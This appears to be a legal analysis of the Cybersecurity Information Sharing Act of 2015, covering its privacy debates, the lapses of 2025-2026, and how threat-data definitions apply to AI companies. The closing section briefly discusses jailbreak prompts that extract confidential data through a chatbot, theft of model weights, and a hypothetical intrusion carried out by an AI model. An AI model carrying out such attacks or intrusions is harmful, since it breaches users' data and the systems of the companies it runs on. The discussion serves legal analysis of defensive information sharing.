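A plaintiff or regulator could challenge that reading. Section 1504(d) protects data provided "under this subchapter", and the same section makes the DHS process the government's way of receiving electronic submissions under the subchapter. They could therefore argue that an email sent straight to the FBI falls outside the subchapter. DHS and DOJ have the better argument, because the Act allows sharing with any federal agency and does not require companies to use the DHS process. It also specifies how agencies should handle indicators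 that arrive by other routes.

In practice, however, the FBI might treat the email as an ordinary crime report, which it may use more freely. A company that writes to the FBI would be wise to state that it is sharing the data under CISA 2015.

Data that a company shared while the law was in force also stays protected after the law lapses. When CISA 2015 lapsed in 2025, Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) advised companies that their earlier submissions were still protected.

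The contents of a report can matter more than the channel used to send it. DHS and DOJ warn that a company loses these protections, along with its protection from lawsuits, if it knowingly leaves in irrelevant personal information. A company that uses the approved web form but knowingly attaches a customer's irrelevant medical records could have less protection than one that emails the FBI only the attacker's address.

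## How did the privacy dispute shape the law, and are its safeguards enough?

Congress debated threat sharing for four years before passing CISA 2015, and much of the debate was about privacy. Critics feared that companies would hand customers' personal data to the NSA and the police without legal consequences. The final law sends the data through a civilian department and requires companies to remove some personal information, but it omits the stricter removal duty that critics wanted. Recent government reviews have found no wrongly shared personal data, but they would miss many of the cases that worried the critics, so they are weak evidence that the safeguards work.

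### From CISPA to the 2014 Senate bill

In May 2011 the White House sent Congress a draft law that combined threat sharing with minimum security standards for critical infrastructure. Later that year Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, introduced a narrower bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA).

The Obama administration threatened to veto CISPA. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* of April 25, 2012, it objected that companies could send data to agencies without first removing personal information. The bill would also have protected a company that acted on threat data even if doing so broke federal criminal law or caused deaths. And it treated domestic cybersecurity as intelligence work, whereas the White House wanted DHS to oversee the exchange.

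The Obama administration's threat to veto CISPA put it on the same side as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and against the many technology companies that supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama sides with privacy advocates, threatens CISPA veto* (2012). The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the bill. One planned amendment would have let the government make reasonable efforts to limit the effect on privacy, but the newspaper said this was far from requiring companies to remove personal data before sharing it.

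The House passed CISPA the next day by 248 votes to 168 (The Next Web, *The House passes CISPA with a vote of 248 to 168*, 2012), after limiting the purposes for which agencies could use the data. The Senate did not take it up; senators were working on the broader Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which included most of an earlier bill on threat sharing. The Cybersecurity Act twice failed to get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

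Rogers tried again in 2013. EPIC's *White House Threatens to Veto CISPA Unless Privacy Protections Improved* (2013) reports that privacy groups asked his committee to debate the bill in public, but the committee met in private. The committee removed a broad national security exemption that had weakened the limits on government use, and approved the bill by 18 to 2. According to The Washington Times (2013), the committee rejected amendments from the two Democrats who voted no, Adam Schiff and Janice Schakowsky. Rogers insisted, "This is not a surveillance bill."

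The administration welcomed the new limits on agencies but threatened another veto. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2013) objected that companies still had no duty to take reasonable steps to remove irrelevant personal information. It also objected that the lawsuit protection was too broad, because a company might escape liability after knowingly failing to prevent harm. Rogers called the veto threat "flabbergasting", according to Scientific American's *Obama Threatens Veto of CISPA Intelligence Database-Sharing Bill*.

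Before the final vote, the House moved the bill toward civilian control by adopting an amendment from Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. The amendment made DHS the recipient of companies' data instead of the NSA, according to Lawfare's *CISPA Passes in the House*. It also gave DOJ a role in receiving reports, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The bill passed 288 to 127, with 92 Democrats in favor. Hogan Lovells' *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill Passes House with Veto-Proof Margins* noted that this margin was enough to override a veto. But the Senate again took no action.

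In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a heavily revised version of the 2012 sharing bill, but the revised bill went no further. Congress did pass a law authorizing DHS's existing cybersecurity center, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law gave the department a firmer legal basis for the role the White House wanted it to have.

### The competing bills of 2015

The House passed two bills on consecutive days in April 2015. The first, from the Intelligence Committee, focused more on the intelligence agencies and passed by 307 to 116. The second, from the Homeland Security Committee, centered on DHS and passed by 355 to 63. The House then combined them. The White House supported both but wanted narrower protection from lawsuits.

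The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved its own bill, S. 754, by 14 to 1 in March, with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, casting the only vote against it. Supporters tried and failed to attach it to a defense bill in June. By October its sponsors, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, had revised it to permit sharing only for cybersecurity purposes and to require procedures for notifying Americans whose information the government had shared by mistake. The Senate voted 83 to 14 to move ahead with it.

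Many technology companies had supported CISPA, but Apple, Google and Microsoft opposed the Senate bill. Apple said of its customers, "we don't believe security should come at the expense of their privacy". A Wall Street Journal editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record, linked the industry's opposition to the fallout from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's surveillance programs in 2013.

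On October 27, senators rejected six amendments. The votes are in the U.S. Senate's *Today's Senate Floor Activity* (2015).

| Sponsor | Proposed change | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Companies must make reasonable efforts to remove unrelated personal information, as far as feasible | 41–55 |
| Heller | Agencies must remove personal information they reasonably believe is unrelated to a threat | 47–49 |
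| Coons | DHS must review every indicator and remove certain personal information | 41–54 |
| Franken | Narrower definitions of a threat and an indicator | 35–60 |
| Leahy | No special exemption from the Freedom of Information Act | 37–59 |
| Cotton | Companies may report directly to the FBI or Secret Service and keep full lawsuit protection | 22–73 |

The first four amendments would have reduced the personal data in the system. The Cotton amendment would have weakened civilian control. Because it was defeated, section 1505 does not protect a company's first email to the FBI. The Senate then agreed by voice vote that the bill would expire in ten years, and passed it by 74 to 21. New America's *Senate Passes Dangerous Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2015) treated the close amendment votes as a sign of substantial support for stronger privacy rules.

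Negotiators settled the differences between the House and Senate bills, and Congress put the result in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016, which President Obama signed on December 18, 2015. Members therefore voted on the whole spending package, with no separate vote on the final text of CISA 2015.

On privacy, the final text largely followed the Senate. The enacted law holds companies only to what they know about the data, not to what they "reasonably believe" about it, as the House bill would have. The law kept DHS as the main entry point and ruled out the Department of Defense as a second one. Its lawsuit protection is narrower than CISPA's because it covers monitoring and sharing but not other actions a company takes in response to threat data. However, the final text dropped the Senate's exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct.

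### What the safeguards require

Before a company shares an indicator, the U.S. Code requires it to review the indicator for personal information or use software that removes it. The company must remove information that meets both of these conditions:

- It is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat.
- The company knows, when it shares the indicator, that the information is personal information about a specific individual or identifies one.

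Suppose a hotel clerk receives a malicious email, and the hotel chain wants to warn other hotels. The chain can keep the sender's address, even if it belongs to an innocent person whose account the attackers took over, because other hotels need it to block the attack. But if the security team notices a guest's passport number in the message, it must delete the number.

This duty covers indicators but not defensive measures. DHS and DOJ's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Interim Guidelines* (2016) explain that a defensive measure typically should not need personal information, but they encourage agencies to check defensive measures anyway.

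Federal agencies have a similar duty to remove personal information before sharing an indicator, according to the text on govinfo. If an agency learns that it has shared someone's personal information in violation of the Act, it must notify the person, but only if they are a US citizen or permanent resident.

The privacy guidelines also require agencies to limit how long they keep indicators, protect them from unauthorized access and penalize employees who break the rules. Agencies must promptly destroy personal information that they know is not directly related to any use the Act permits. Since those uses include prosecuting some crimes that don't involve computers, an agency may be able to keep personal information that has nothing to do with a cyberattack.

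The guidelines acknowledge that people whose information is directly related to a threat cannot consent to the use of that information, see it or correct it, because allowing this would make the indicator less useful. For example, the innocent owner of a hijacked email account may never learn that several agencies hold the address.

DHS's Automated Indicator Sharing system provides another check by applying rules that remove unrelated personal information. Agencies that receive data from the system may assume this has worked. However, DHS cannot add a slower privacy check to this real-time process on its own. Under the U.S. Code, the heads of all seven agencies that receive the data must agree to any control that could delay or change it on its way to them, so the Secretary of Defense, for example, could block a new check.

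Finally, the Act requires outside reviews. The inspectors general of the seven agencies must report jointly every two years on how the government handles shared data. The Act also required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to issue within three years a one-time independent report on the removal of personal information.

### Is "knows" too weak a standard?

Wyden argued that companies should have to take some affirmative step to protect their customers. His amendment required only reasonable efforts "to the extent feasible".

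In the hotel example, suppose the software automatically sends the whole email and nobody notices the guest's passport number. Under the enacted law, the hotel has probably met its duty because it did not know the number was there. Under Wyden's amendment, a court could ask whether an ordinary filter would have caught it. The Act does require companies to check, either by review or with software, but it sets no minimum quality for either method.

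Burr and Feinstein replied that a less certain standard would expose companies to lawsuits and discourage them from sharing. Burr also warned that delays would defeat the bill's purpose of stopping attacks before they spread. His warning has some merit because, according to the Congressional Research Service, some threat data is useful for only seconds or even milliseconds, which may leave no time for a person to check it.

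Dean Heller, a Nevada Republican, had a good answer to the point about uncertainty. The House bill already applied a "reasonably believes" standard to companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had praised that bill. Heller asked why the government could not meet a standard that businesses could accept for themselves. Burr said the two bills differed enough that the same words would have different effects, but he did not explain how.

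The need for speed is also a weaker objection to Wyden's amendment than it seems, since a reasonable company could use automatic filters and a court would judge its efforts by what was feasible at the time. The amendment would still have increased companies' legal risk, because a plaintiff could dispute what counts as reasonable. But under the enacted law, the harm from a careless check falls on the customer, who usually has no say in whether the company shares information.

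How often this matters depends on what companies send. The Congressional Research Service cited observers who believe threat data seldom needs to include private information. A file hash, for example, reveals nothing about a customer. But it also cited a presidential advisory panel's warning that analysts can sometimes infer private facts from data that seemed harmless when it was collected. Removing names from the data would not prevent such inferences.

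### Does the law override too many privacy protections?

In the Senate debate, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, warned that the bill "preempts all laws" against sharing personal information. The White House had similarly objected in 2012 that the CISPA bill would repeal parts of electronic surveillance law without replacing them with equivalent safeguards.

Durbin's description was broader than the law Congress enacted, which overrides other laws only for the activities it authorizes. It does not authorize a company to share a customer's entire mailbox just because one message contains malware. But if a customer's details belong in an indicator, the customer cannot use a privacy statute to block the sharing.

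The first of supporters' two main replies was that the program is voluntary. Burr urged companies that disliked the bill not to deprive others of the chance to take part. This argument answers the companies' objections better than their customers', because the company decides whether to share. A customer can try to negotiate a contract that forbids sharing, but few consumers are in a position to do that.

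The second reply was that better security protects privacy. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Passes Landmark Cybersecurity Bill* (2015), Burr said the bill "better secures Americans private information from foreign hackers." This is a fair point, because a warning that stops a break-in at a hospital may protect thousands of patients' records. It justifies sharing the attacker's address, but not letting a company overlook a patient's name in the same file.

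The override may matter most when companies share with each other. Data that stays between companies does not pass through the DHS filter, the inspectors general do not review it, and the privacy guidelines cover only federal agencies. The main protection is the company's duty to remove personal information, which customers have little ability to enforce. A customer could sue if the company knowingly left in irrelevant personal details, but would have to discover the sharing and prove what the company knew.

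### How much reaches the NSA and the police?

Privacy groups had warned from the start that personal data would end up with the military. Access Now's *White House — and 14 year olds — reject CISPA* criticized CISPA for "indiscriminate sharing" of such data with military and other agencies. The civilian entry point was meant to address this fear, but it affects how the data reaches the military more than whether it does, because DHS must pass the data on to the Department of Defense.

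Feinstein defended this arrangement because DHS would give the data an extra "scrub" before anyone else received it. The Coons amendment would have required DHS to review every indicator. The law instead relies on automatic rules, which suit ordinary technical data such as internet addresses but may work poorly on a free-text description of an attack.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the most recent joint review, confirms that the NSA was one of three Defense Department bodies that received indicators and defensive measures through Automated Indicator Sharing in 2023 and 2024. DOJ received 184,310 items through the system in 2023 and 123,172 in 2024. These totals do not show how many items contained personal information, or how many came from companies rather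 than government agencies, the system's main source.

It is harder to tell how the police use the data. The Act requires the inspectors general to report how many times the government used shared information to prosecute the crimes listed in the Act. DOJ told them it does not track this number, because evidence in a case may come from many sources. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall any case that used shared information as evidence.

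That answer is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out the use of shared indicators in investigations. An FBI agent might use a shared internet address to identify a suspect, then obtain the suspect's records with a warrant. The prosecutor would present those records in court and might never mention the address. Critics were worried about both investigations and trials, and the government has no count of how often shared indicators are used in either.

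The Defense Department was also slow to adopt the required policies. MeriTalk's *DoD IG Chides Agency on CISA Cyber Threat Sharing Steps* describes an early review by the department's inspector general, which found that the NSA and three other components had not fully implemented the law. Two of the four, including U.S. Cyber Command, had no agency-level policies for sharing indicators. The department was still the government's "only laggard" in December 2019, according to Nextgov's *Government Makes Strides Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2020).

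By the 2025 review, the inspectors general considered every agency's policies sufficient. But the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said they used their own policies instead of the government's four joint documents on the Act, which include the privacy guidelines. The reviewers found that these policies met the Act's requirements, though the public cannot easily check that from a short entry in a table.

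### What the inspectors general found, and what they could miss

In the 2025 review, all seven agencies said they had not shared personal information unrelated to a threat, and none had received a notice about a failure to remove it. They also knew of no harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties, so they had taken no steps to reduce any. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2025 that other recent reviews had not found personal information shared in violation of the Act either.

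Much of this rests on what officials told the reviewers. The inspectors general interviewed staff and tested examples of shared data for personal information "as needed", but the report does not give the number of examples or the results. Only the Defense Department and Treasury reviews were full audits under government auditing standards.

The officials also answered only part of the question. Congress wanted to know whether companies had wrongly sent personal information to the government and whether agencies had wrongly shared it among themselves. The report records only that the agencies had not shared such information. The lack of notices is some evidence about what companies sent, but an agency would issue a notice only if someone spotted the problem.

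The "knows" standard also limits what a search for violations can reveal. A company that unknowingly sends a customer's medical details probably hasn't violated the Act, so the search could find nothing even if agencies hold a lot of unrelated personal data. The people affected are unlikely to complain, because the Act does not require anyone to tell them about a company's innocent mistake.

None of this suggests that agencies are hiding abuses. Most indicators are technical, and quite possibly very little personal information gets through. But interviews cannot establish what was in the about 10.3 million indicators and defensive measures that DHS received through its automated system in 2024, almost ten times as many as in 2023. A published check of a random sample could show how often unrelated personal information gets past the filters, whether or not the sender knew it was there.

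## What happened when the law expired in 2025?

CISA 2015 expired on September 30, 2025, under a ten-year limit that senators had put on it, and a government shutdown began the next day. Congress restored the law after six weeks, but it lapsed again for a few days. Congress has since kept it going with short extensions in government funding bills, each extension lasting less than eight months.

| Date | What happened | Law in force until |
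|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original ten-year term ended | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 | The stopgap funding law that ended the shutdown revived CISA 2015 | January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The first extension ran out | Lapsed |
| February 3, 2026 | A larger spending law extended CISA 2015 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Another stopgap extended it before the deadline | December 11, 2026 |
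| December 8, 2026 | The House introduced a further stopgap bill | March 19, 2027, if enacted |

Both gaps in the law's protections occurred during government shutdowns, according to the law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Once the law's renewal depended on funding bills, a spending dispute could suspend its protections even if nobody objected to them. In September 2026 Congress passed a stopgap in time to avoid another lapse. The House vote was 370 to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

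The December bill, which Matishak reported on the day the House introduced it, would prevent a third gap after December 11.

### What an expiry changes

During a gap, companies share threat data under the laws that applied before 2015.

| Protection lost for new sharing | What a company can still use |
|---|---|
| Dismissal of suits over monitoring and sharing | Ordinary legal defenses, at the ordinary cost |
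| Permission to monitor and share despite privacy laws | Users' consent, or a provider's right to protect its own property |
| Antitrust exemption | The 2014 statement by DOJ and the FTC, which does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Exemption from FOIA | FOIA's own exemptions for trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
| No waiver of privilege or trade secret protection when sharing with the government | Confidentiality agreements, or leaving the sensitive material out |

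Companies that run critical infrastructure can also use the PCII program, which does not expire. DWT advised its clients to revisit their sharing agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing. These agreements can specify who may pass on an indicator, but they cannot stop a customer who never signed them from suing.

Customers also lose protections in a lapse, because CISA 2015 contains both the duty to remove personal information before sharing and the limits on what agencies may do with the data. If a company sends the FBI an indicator during a lapse, only other laws and the FBI's own policies restrict how the FBI uses it. But privacy statutes such as the Wiretap Act again apply in full, so customers may gain more from a lapse than they lose.

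The government can keep running its side of the exchange. The expiry left the CISA agency's core powers intact but might severely limit its sharing, according to DWT's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The Congressional Research Service thought the technology behind Automated Indicator Sharing might survive a lapse, because DHS was building it under older powers before the 2015 law passed.

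### Data shared before a lapse

A savings clause protects what companies did while the law was in force. CISA 2015 continues to apply to authorized actions taken before it lapsed and to information obtained through them, according to *§1510 Effective period*, PolicyRisk's copy of the relevant section of the United States Code.

Suppose a bank sent the CISA agency the address of a malicious server on September 29, 2025, and somebody sued over it in late October. The court would still have to dismiss the case, even though the law had since lapsed. The agency would also still have to withhold the address from FOIA requesters.

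The clause is less clear about information received before a lapse and shared again during it. Suppose the bank gave the address to its ISAC on September 29, and the ISAC forwarded it to other banks a week later. The ISAC could argue that the clause preserves the whole Act for information obtained before the lapse, including the protection for sharing it again. A plaintiff would answer that forwarding is a new act, since DHS and DOJ treat each transmission separately. The plaintiff's reading seems more natural because section 1505 protects acts of sharing, and this one happened after the law lapsed, so a cautious ISAC would not have relied on the clause.

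### Did the later extensions cover the gaps?

Now suppose a cloud company emailed an indicator to a competitor on October 20, 2025, during the first gap, and a customer whose details were in the indicator sues in 2027. The savings clause does not clearly help the company, because the law was not in force when it sent the email. The company's defense depends on whether Congress revived the law retroactively.

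The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry. The amended text supports this reading. Congress replaced the 2025 end date with one in 2026, so the section now describes a single period that began on December 18, 2015, without a break for either lapse. An email sent in October 2025 falls within that period.

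The customer also has a serious argument. Courts generally presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. They are especially wary when the change would take away an existing claim, as it would here. A new end date may not be clear enough.

Congress has used plainer wording for retroactive extensions elsewhere. The September 2026 stopgap, printed in the Congressional Record on govinfo, provides that if it became law late, its extension of the national flood insurance program would apply "as if it were in effect on September 30, 2026". Its clause extending CISA 2015 has no such wording. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act* (2025) would have changed CISA 2015's end date and stated that the change took effect as if enacted on October 1, 2025. Its drafters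 apparently did not want to rely on a new date alone. But Congress never passed that bill, so it is weak evidence of what the February law means.

The cloud company probably has the better textual argument, but it could lose. Its position is strongest if it acted in October as though the law were still in force, for example by removing irrelevant personal information, because retroactive protection would still depend on meeting the Act's conditions.

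Even a clear retroactive clause would do little to encourage sharing during a gap, because a lawyer deciding whether to approve an email on October 20 could not know that Congress would revive the law three weeks later.

### Did companies stop sharing?

One legislative staffer expected the flow of threat data to fall by 80 to 90 percent if the law expired. Even after the first two lapses, the Congressional Research Service warned that private exchanges of threat data and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions.

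Nobody appears to have published figures showing that sharing fell after the law expired. When Congress revived the law in November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that officials, executives and experts feared the government was receiving less information from businesses. Most of the officials and executives who expressed this fear wanted the law back.

A year later, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quoted Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

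Daniel's account deserves some weight because he favors renewal and had little reason to play down the damage. But he is describing a year in which the law was mostly in force, so his remark is weaker evidence about the six weeks when it was not. His members had also already joined a body set up for sharing, with agreements, software and habits in place, so they were probably among the last companies that would stop. His experience would not include a hospital that decided in October 2025 not to join an ISAC.

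A count of indicators before, during and after the first gap would be better evidence, but it would need careful interpretation. The number of indicators in DHS's automated system rose tenfold in 2024 with no change in the law, so a large fall in late 2025 could also be ordinary variation. Because most of the system's indicators come from government agencies, a steady total could hide a collapse in what companies send. The count would also miss the emails that security teams send each other, because no government system tracks them.

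Other changes at the same time make the effect of the lapse harder to isolate. Daniel noted that the CISA agency was issuing fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now added context to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogs. He blamed both on staff and funding cuts. A company that noticed less useful data from the government in 2026 might wrongly blame the lapse.

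The evidence that the law helps is also weaker than its supporters suggest. Wiley credits CISA 2015 with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. It quotes an FBI official, Brett Leatherman, praising telecommunications companies for letting the bureau's technical teams in. He may well have thought that legal protection made them more willing, but he does not mention the law in the quoted remark.

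The collapse in sharing that some people predicted probably did not happen, at least among companies that already shared, though a smaller fall is quite possible. Six weeks is a poor test of a permanent expiry, because companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law and many could continue under existing agreements while they waited. Repeated short renewals may do slower damage. Andrew Grosso, a former federal prosecutor quoted by Security Magazine in January 2026, argued that perpetual uncertainty can hinder threat reporting and that temporary extensions may not restore confidence. This is a lawyer's opinion, but it fits Daniel's concern about newcomers. A company that needs a year to negotiate agreements and connect its systems has little reason to begin when the protection may expire in ten weeks.

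### The dispute over a long-term renewal

Long-term renewal has support in both parties, both chambers and the White House. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. A chair largely decides which bills the committee votes on, and in 2025 Paul canceled a committee meeting. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, said members had expected to consider a renewal at that meeting. The short extensions got around Paul because they were part of funding bills.

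Paul told Roll Call in the autumn of 2026 that he would support a long-term renewal if Congress adopted his amendment against government pressure on online speech. He said the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to threaten companies such as Twitter and Facebook. Paul objects to the CISA agency's efforts under the Biden administration to influence how platforms moderated posts, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

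There is a case for joining the two issues. The agency Paul wants to restrain also runs the government's main channel for threat data, and a senator who stops blocking a bill that others badly want may not get another chance to change how the agency behaves. But blocking CISA 2015 does not restrain those contacts. An ordinary post about a vaccine is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, and the agency's core powers do not come from the 2015 law. Peters accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law, but Paul's demand does not depend on that confusion, because Congress can attach a limit on officials to any bill.

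The amendment's effect on threat sharing depends on its wording. A ban on threatening platforms over lawful posts would still let the agency warn a platform that hackers had taken over some of its accounts. A broad ban on discussing content might make officials hesitate to give that warning, since hijacked accounts also publish posts. Paul said he had talked to Peters about the amendment several times without making progress.

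Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the law through September 2035. The first would change nothing else. The second, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, contains the retroactive clause and would rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act, which would end the confusion with the agency that shares the law's current acronym.

The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill from its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. The bill would also extend the law through 2035, with some changes, including new wording on AI. The full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

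The Trump administration supports renewing the law, which puts it at odds with a Republican committee chairman. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had earlier called for an extension without changes, said in 2026 that the administration was "pushing for a long-term reauthorization", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, for a November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity also wanted long-term renewal. Their support does not show what effect the lapses had.

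Supporters have also tried to bypass Paul's committee by adding the renewal to the annual defense bill. This failed in 2025, when the compromise between the two chambers left the renewal out, as Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* explains. DiMolfetta reported that the 35 business groups that appealed to Congress in November 2026 wanted it to try the defense bill again. The House version of the bill contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not, so negotiators have to decide whether to include it.

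Supporters of renewal disagree about how long it should last. A ten-year renewal would give companies the certainty to invest in sharing, but it would also remove the deadline that makes Congress revisit the law. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give lawmakers time to update it for AI without the threat of another lapse.

Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Paul will lose the committee chair. Matishak reported that Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, is expected to lead the committee. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the law for ten years without changes. If Congress accepts the House's March date, it will next have to decide on an extension about two months after the new committee begins work. Paul or any other senator could still slow a bill on the Senate floor.

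## Does AI security data count as a cyber threat indicator?

CISA 2015 protects an AI company only when the company shares a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, and Congress defined both terms without mentioning AI. The definitions concern attacks on computer systems and the data in them. Evidence that someone broke into a server to steal model weights easily qualifies, but evidence that someone asked a model how to make a virus more contagious probably does not. It is less clear whether evidence of distillation qualifies, because the companies doing it may be paying for every answer they collect.

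### What the definitions cover

Section 1501 of Title 6 originally contained the definitions, but in December 2022 Congress replaced the most important ones with references to section 650, according to the notes to section 1501 on govinfo. The full wording is now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). Section 650 is part of the Homeland Security Act, so the definitions remain in force if CISA 2015 lapses, but the protections that depend on them do not.

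Section 650 adopts the general federal definition of an information system as an organized set of resources for collecting, processing, keeping or sharing information. It also includes industrial control systems, such as the equipment that runs a power plant. The servers that store model weights or answer customers' requests are information systems.

A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through" an information system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or the information in it. An attacker harms confidentiality by copying secret data, integrity by altering data, and availability by shutting out people who need the data. The attack does not have to succeed. The definition excludes conduct that the First Amendment protects, such as a blog post criticizing a company's security.

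A security vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls are technical and organizational safeguards against unauthorized efforts to harm a system or its information. At an AI company, they might include a password check or a rule that two employees must approve any copying of the model weights. DHS and DOJ point out that a vulnerability, unlike a threat, doesn't have to involve harm to a system, so a company can share a flaw that nobody has exploited.

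An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" one of the items in this table.

| Item on the statutory list | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance: probing or watching a system for weaknesses, in connection with a known or suspected threat | Repeated scans of the servers that store weights |
| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | The steps an intruder took to get around a login check |
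| A security vulnerability, or unusual activity that appears to reveal one | A flaw in the software that runs the model |
| A method of tricking a legitimate user into helping to defeat a security control | A fake message from the IT department that collects an engineer's password |
| Malicious cyber command and control: a method of remotely finding, entering or using a system without authority | The address of a server that controls malware on the company's network |
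| The actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen information | A statement that intruders copied part of a model's weights |
| Any other attribute of a threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it | The hours at which the attackers were active |
| Any combination of these | A report that gives the address, the method and the stolen files |

The word "necessary" excludes much surrounding material, but some background can qualify. DHS and DOJ give the example of a system's behavior before an attack, if readers need that information to understand the attack method. An AI company could therefore report how much data normally leaves its weight storage, so others can see why one transfer stood out.

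If a fact fits only the catch-all item for "any other attribute" of a threat, and another law forbids disclosing it, the fact is not an indicator and the Act's override of conflicting laws does not allow a company to share it. A company that wants to share records of its users would therefore do better to rely on one of the more specific items.

### The terms-of-service exclusion

Conduct is not a cybersecurity threat if it "solely" breaks a consumer term of service or a consumer license. For example, if a customer shares a chatbot subscription with a roommate, the company may close the account, but it can't treat the sharing alone as a cybersecurity threat.

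DHS and DOJ emphasize the word "solely" and read the exclusion to cover only conduct that does not otherwise meet the definition of a threat. Many contracts forbid hacking, so a customer who hacks a service also breaks its terms, but that breach does not take the hacking outside the Act.

That reading makes the exclusion almost redundant, since conduct that fails the definition is already outside it. Someone suing a company over shared data could argue that Congress meant something broader, namely that a consumer contract cannot, on its own, make an action "unauthorized". A customer's action that only the contract forbids would then never be a threat, even if it harmed the company. The two readings give the same answer for most hacking, but they may not for distillation.

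The word "consumer," which section 650 does not define, also limits the exclusion. AI companies sell subscriptions to individuals and sell access to businesses under separate commercial terms. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover a breach of the commercial terms. But breaching a business contract is not in itself a cyberattack, so the company must still show an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its information.

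The exclusion for terms-of-service violations applies to threats, not to vulnerabilities. Protecting a system from a vulnerability is also a cybersecurity purpose, so a company can share information about a flaw in its product even if everyone who has exploited it so far has only violated the terms of service.

### How AI data fares

| Data | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a break-in to weight storage | Yes | They describe an attack on confidentiality, but the company should extract the relevant entries instead of sending the logs in bulk |
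| Signs that an employee is taking weights | Probably | Permission to open the files is not permission to remove them |
| Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | It depends on the safeguard | A safeguard for systems or data is a security control; one that only blocks dangerous advice may not be |
| Query patterns and account clusters that suggest distillation | Disputed | The campaign may be an attack on the model or a customer's breach of contract |
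| Accounts using a model to hack others | Yes, for data about the hacking | The threatened system can belong to anyone |
| Accounts seeking help with biological weapons | Probably not | The danger is to people, not to an information system |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Mostly no | They describe what a model can do, though a specific flaw found in a test can qualify |
| Vulnerabilities found by AI | Yes | The definition does not depend on who or what finds the flaw |
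| An intrusion by an AI model with no human attacker | Probably | A threat is an "action", and the definition does not require a human actor |

The definition can cover an engineer who steals weights using a valid login and permission to open the files. The effort to harm confidentiality must be unauthorized, and no company authorizes an engineer to take its weights to a competitor. The company can share how the engineer got the files out, for example by copying them in small pieces to a personal account. Other companies rarely need the engineer's name to watch for the same method. DHS and DOJ list performance reviews and disciplinary records among information unlikely to relate directly to a threat, so the company should leave those out.

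Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, often called jailbreaks, raise a question that did not come up with older software: which of those safeguards are security controls? Suppose a bank's chatbot can look up account records, and a prompt gets it to reveal another customer's balance. The safeguard protected confidential data, so the prompt is a method of defeating a security control.

A filter that stops a model from writing malware is less certain to count as a security control. It protects other people's systems, and the definition of a security control does not specify whose system the control must protect. But a plaintiff could answer that the filter, unlike a firewall, limits what a model produces and does not guard any particular system. A filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas protects people, so it is hard to call a security control at all. One jailbreak often defeats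 several filters, so a company that wants legal protection could share the technique because it also gets the model to write malware, and leave out any dangerous chemistry the model produced.

**Hacking through a model.** An attacker who uses an AI company's model to break into a hospital acts "through" the company's system against the hospital's. This counts as a threat even though the AI company is not the victim. The company could share the attacker's internet addresses, malware and method. A student who asks how a famous computer worm spread is not a threat, and the First Amendment may well protect the question. An account that supplies the hospital's network addresses and asks for a way in is more likely to count as a threat. The prompts may help describe the attack, but communications privacy law makes it harder to share users' words.

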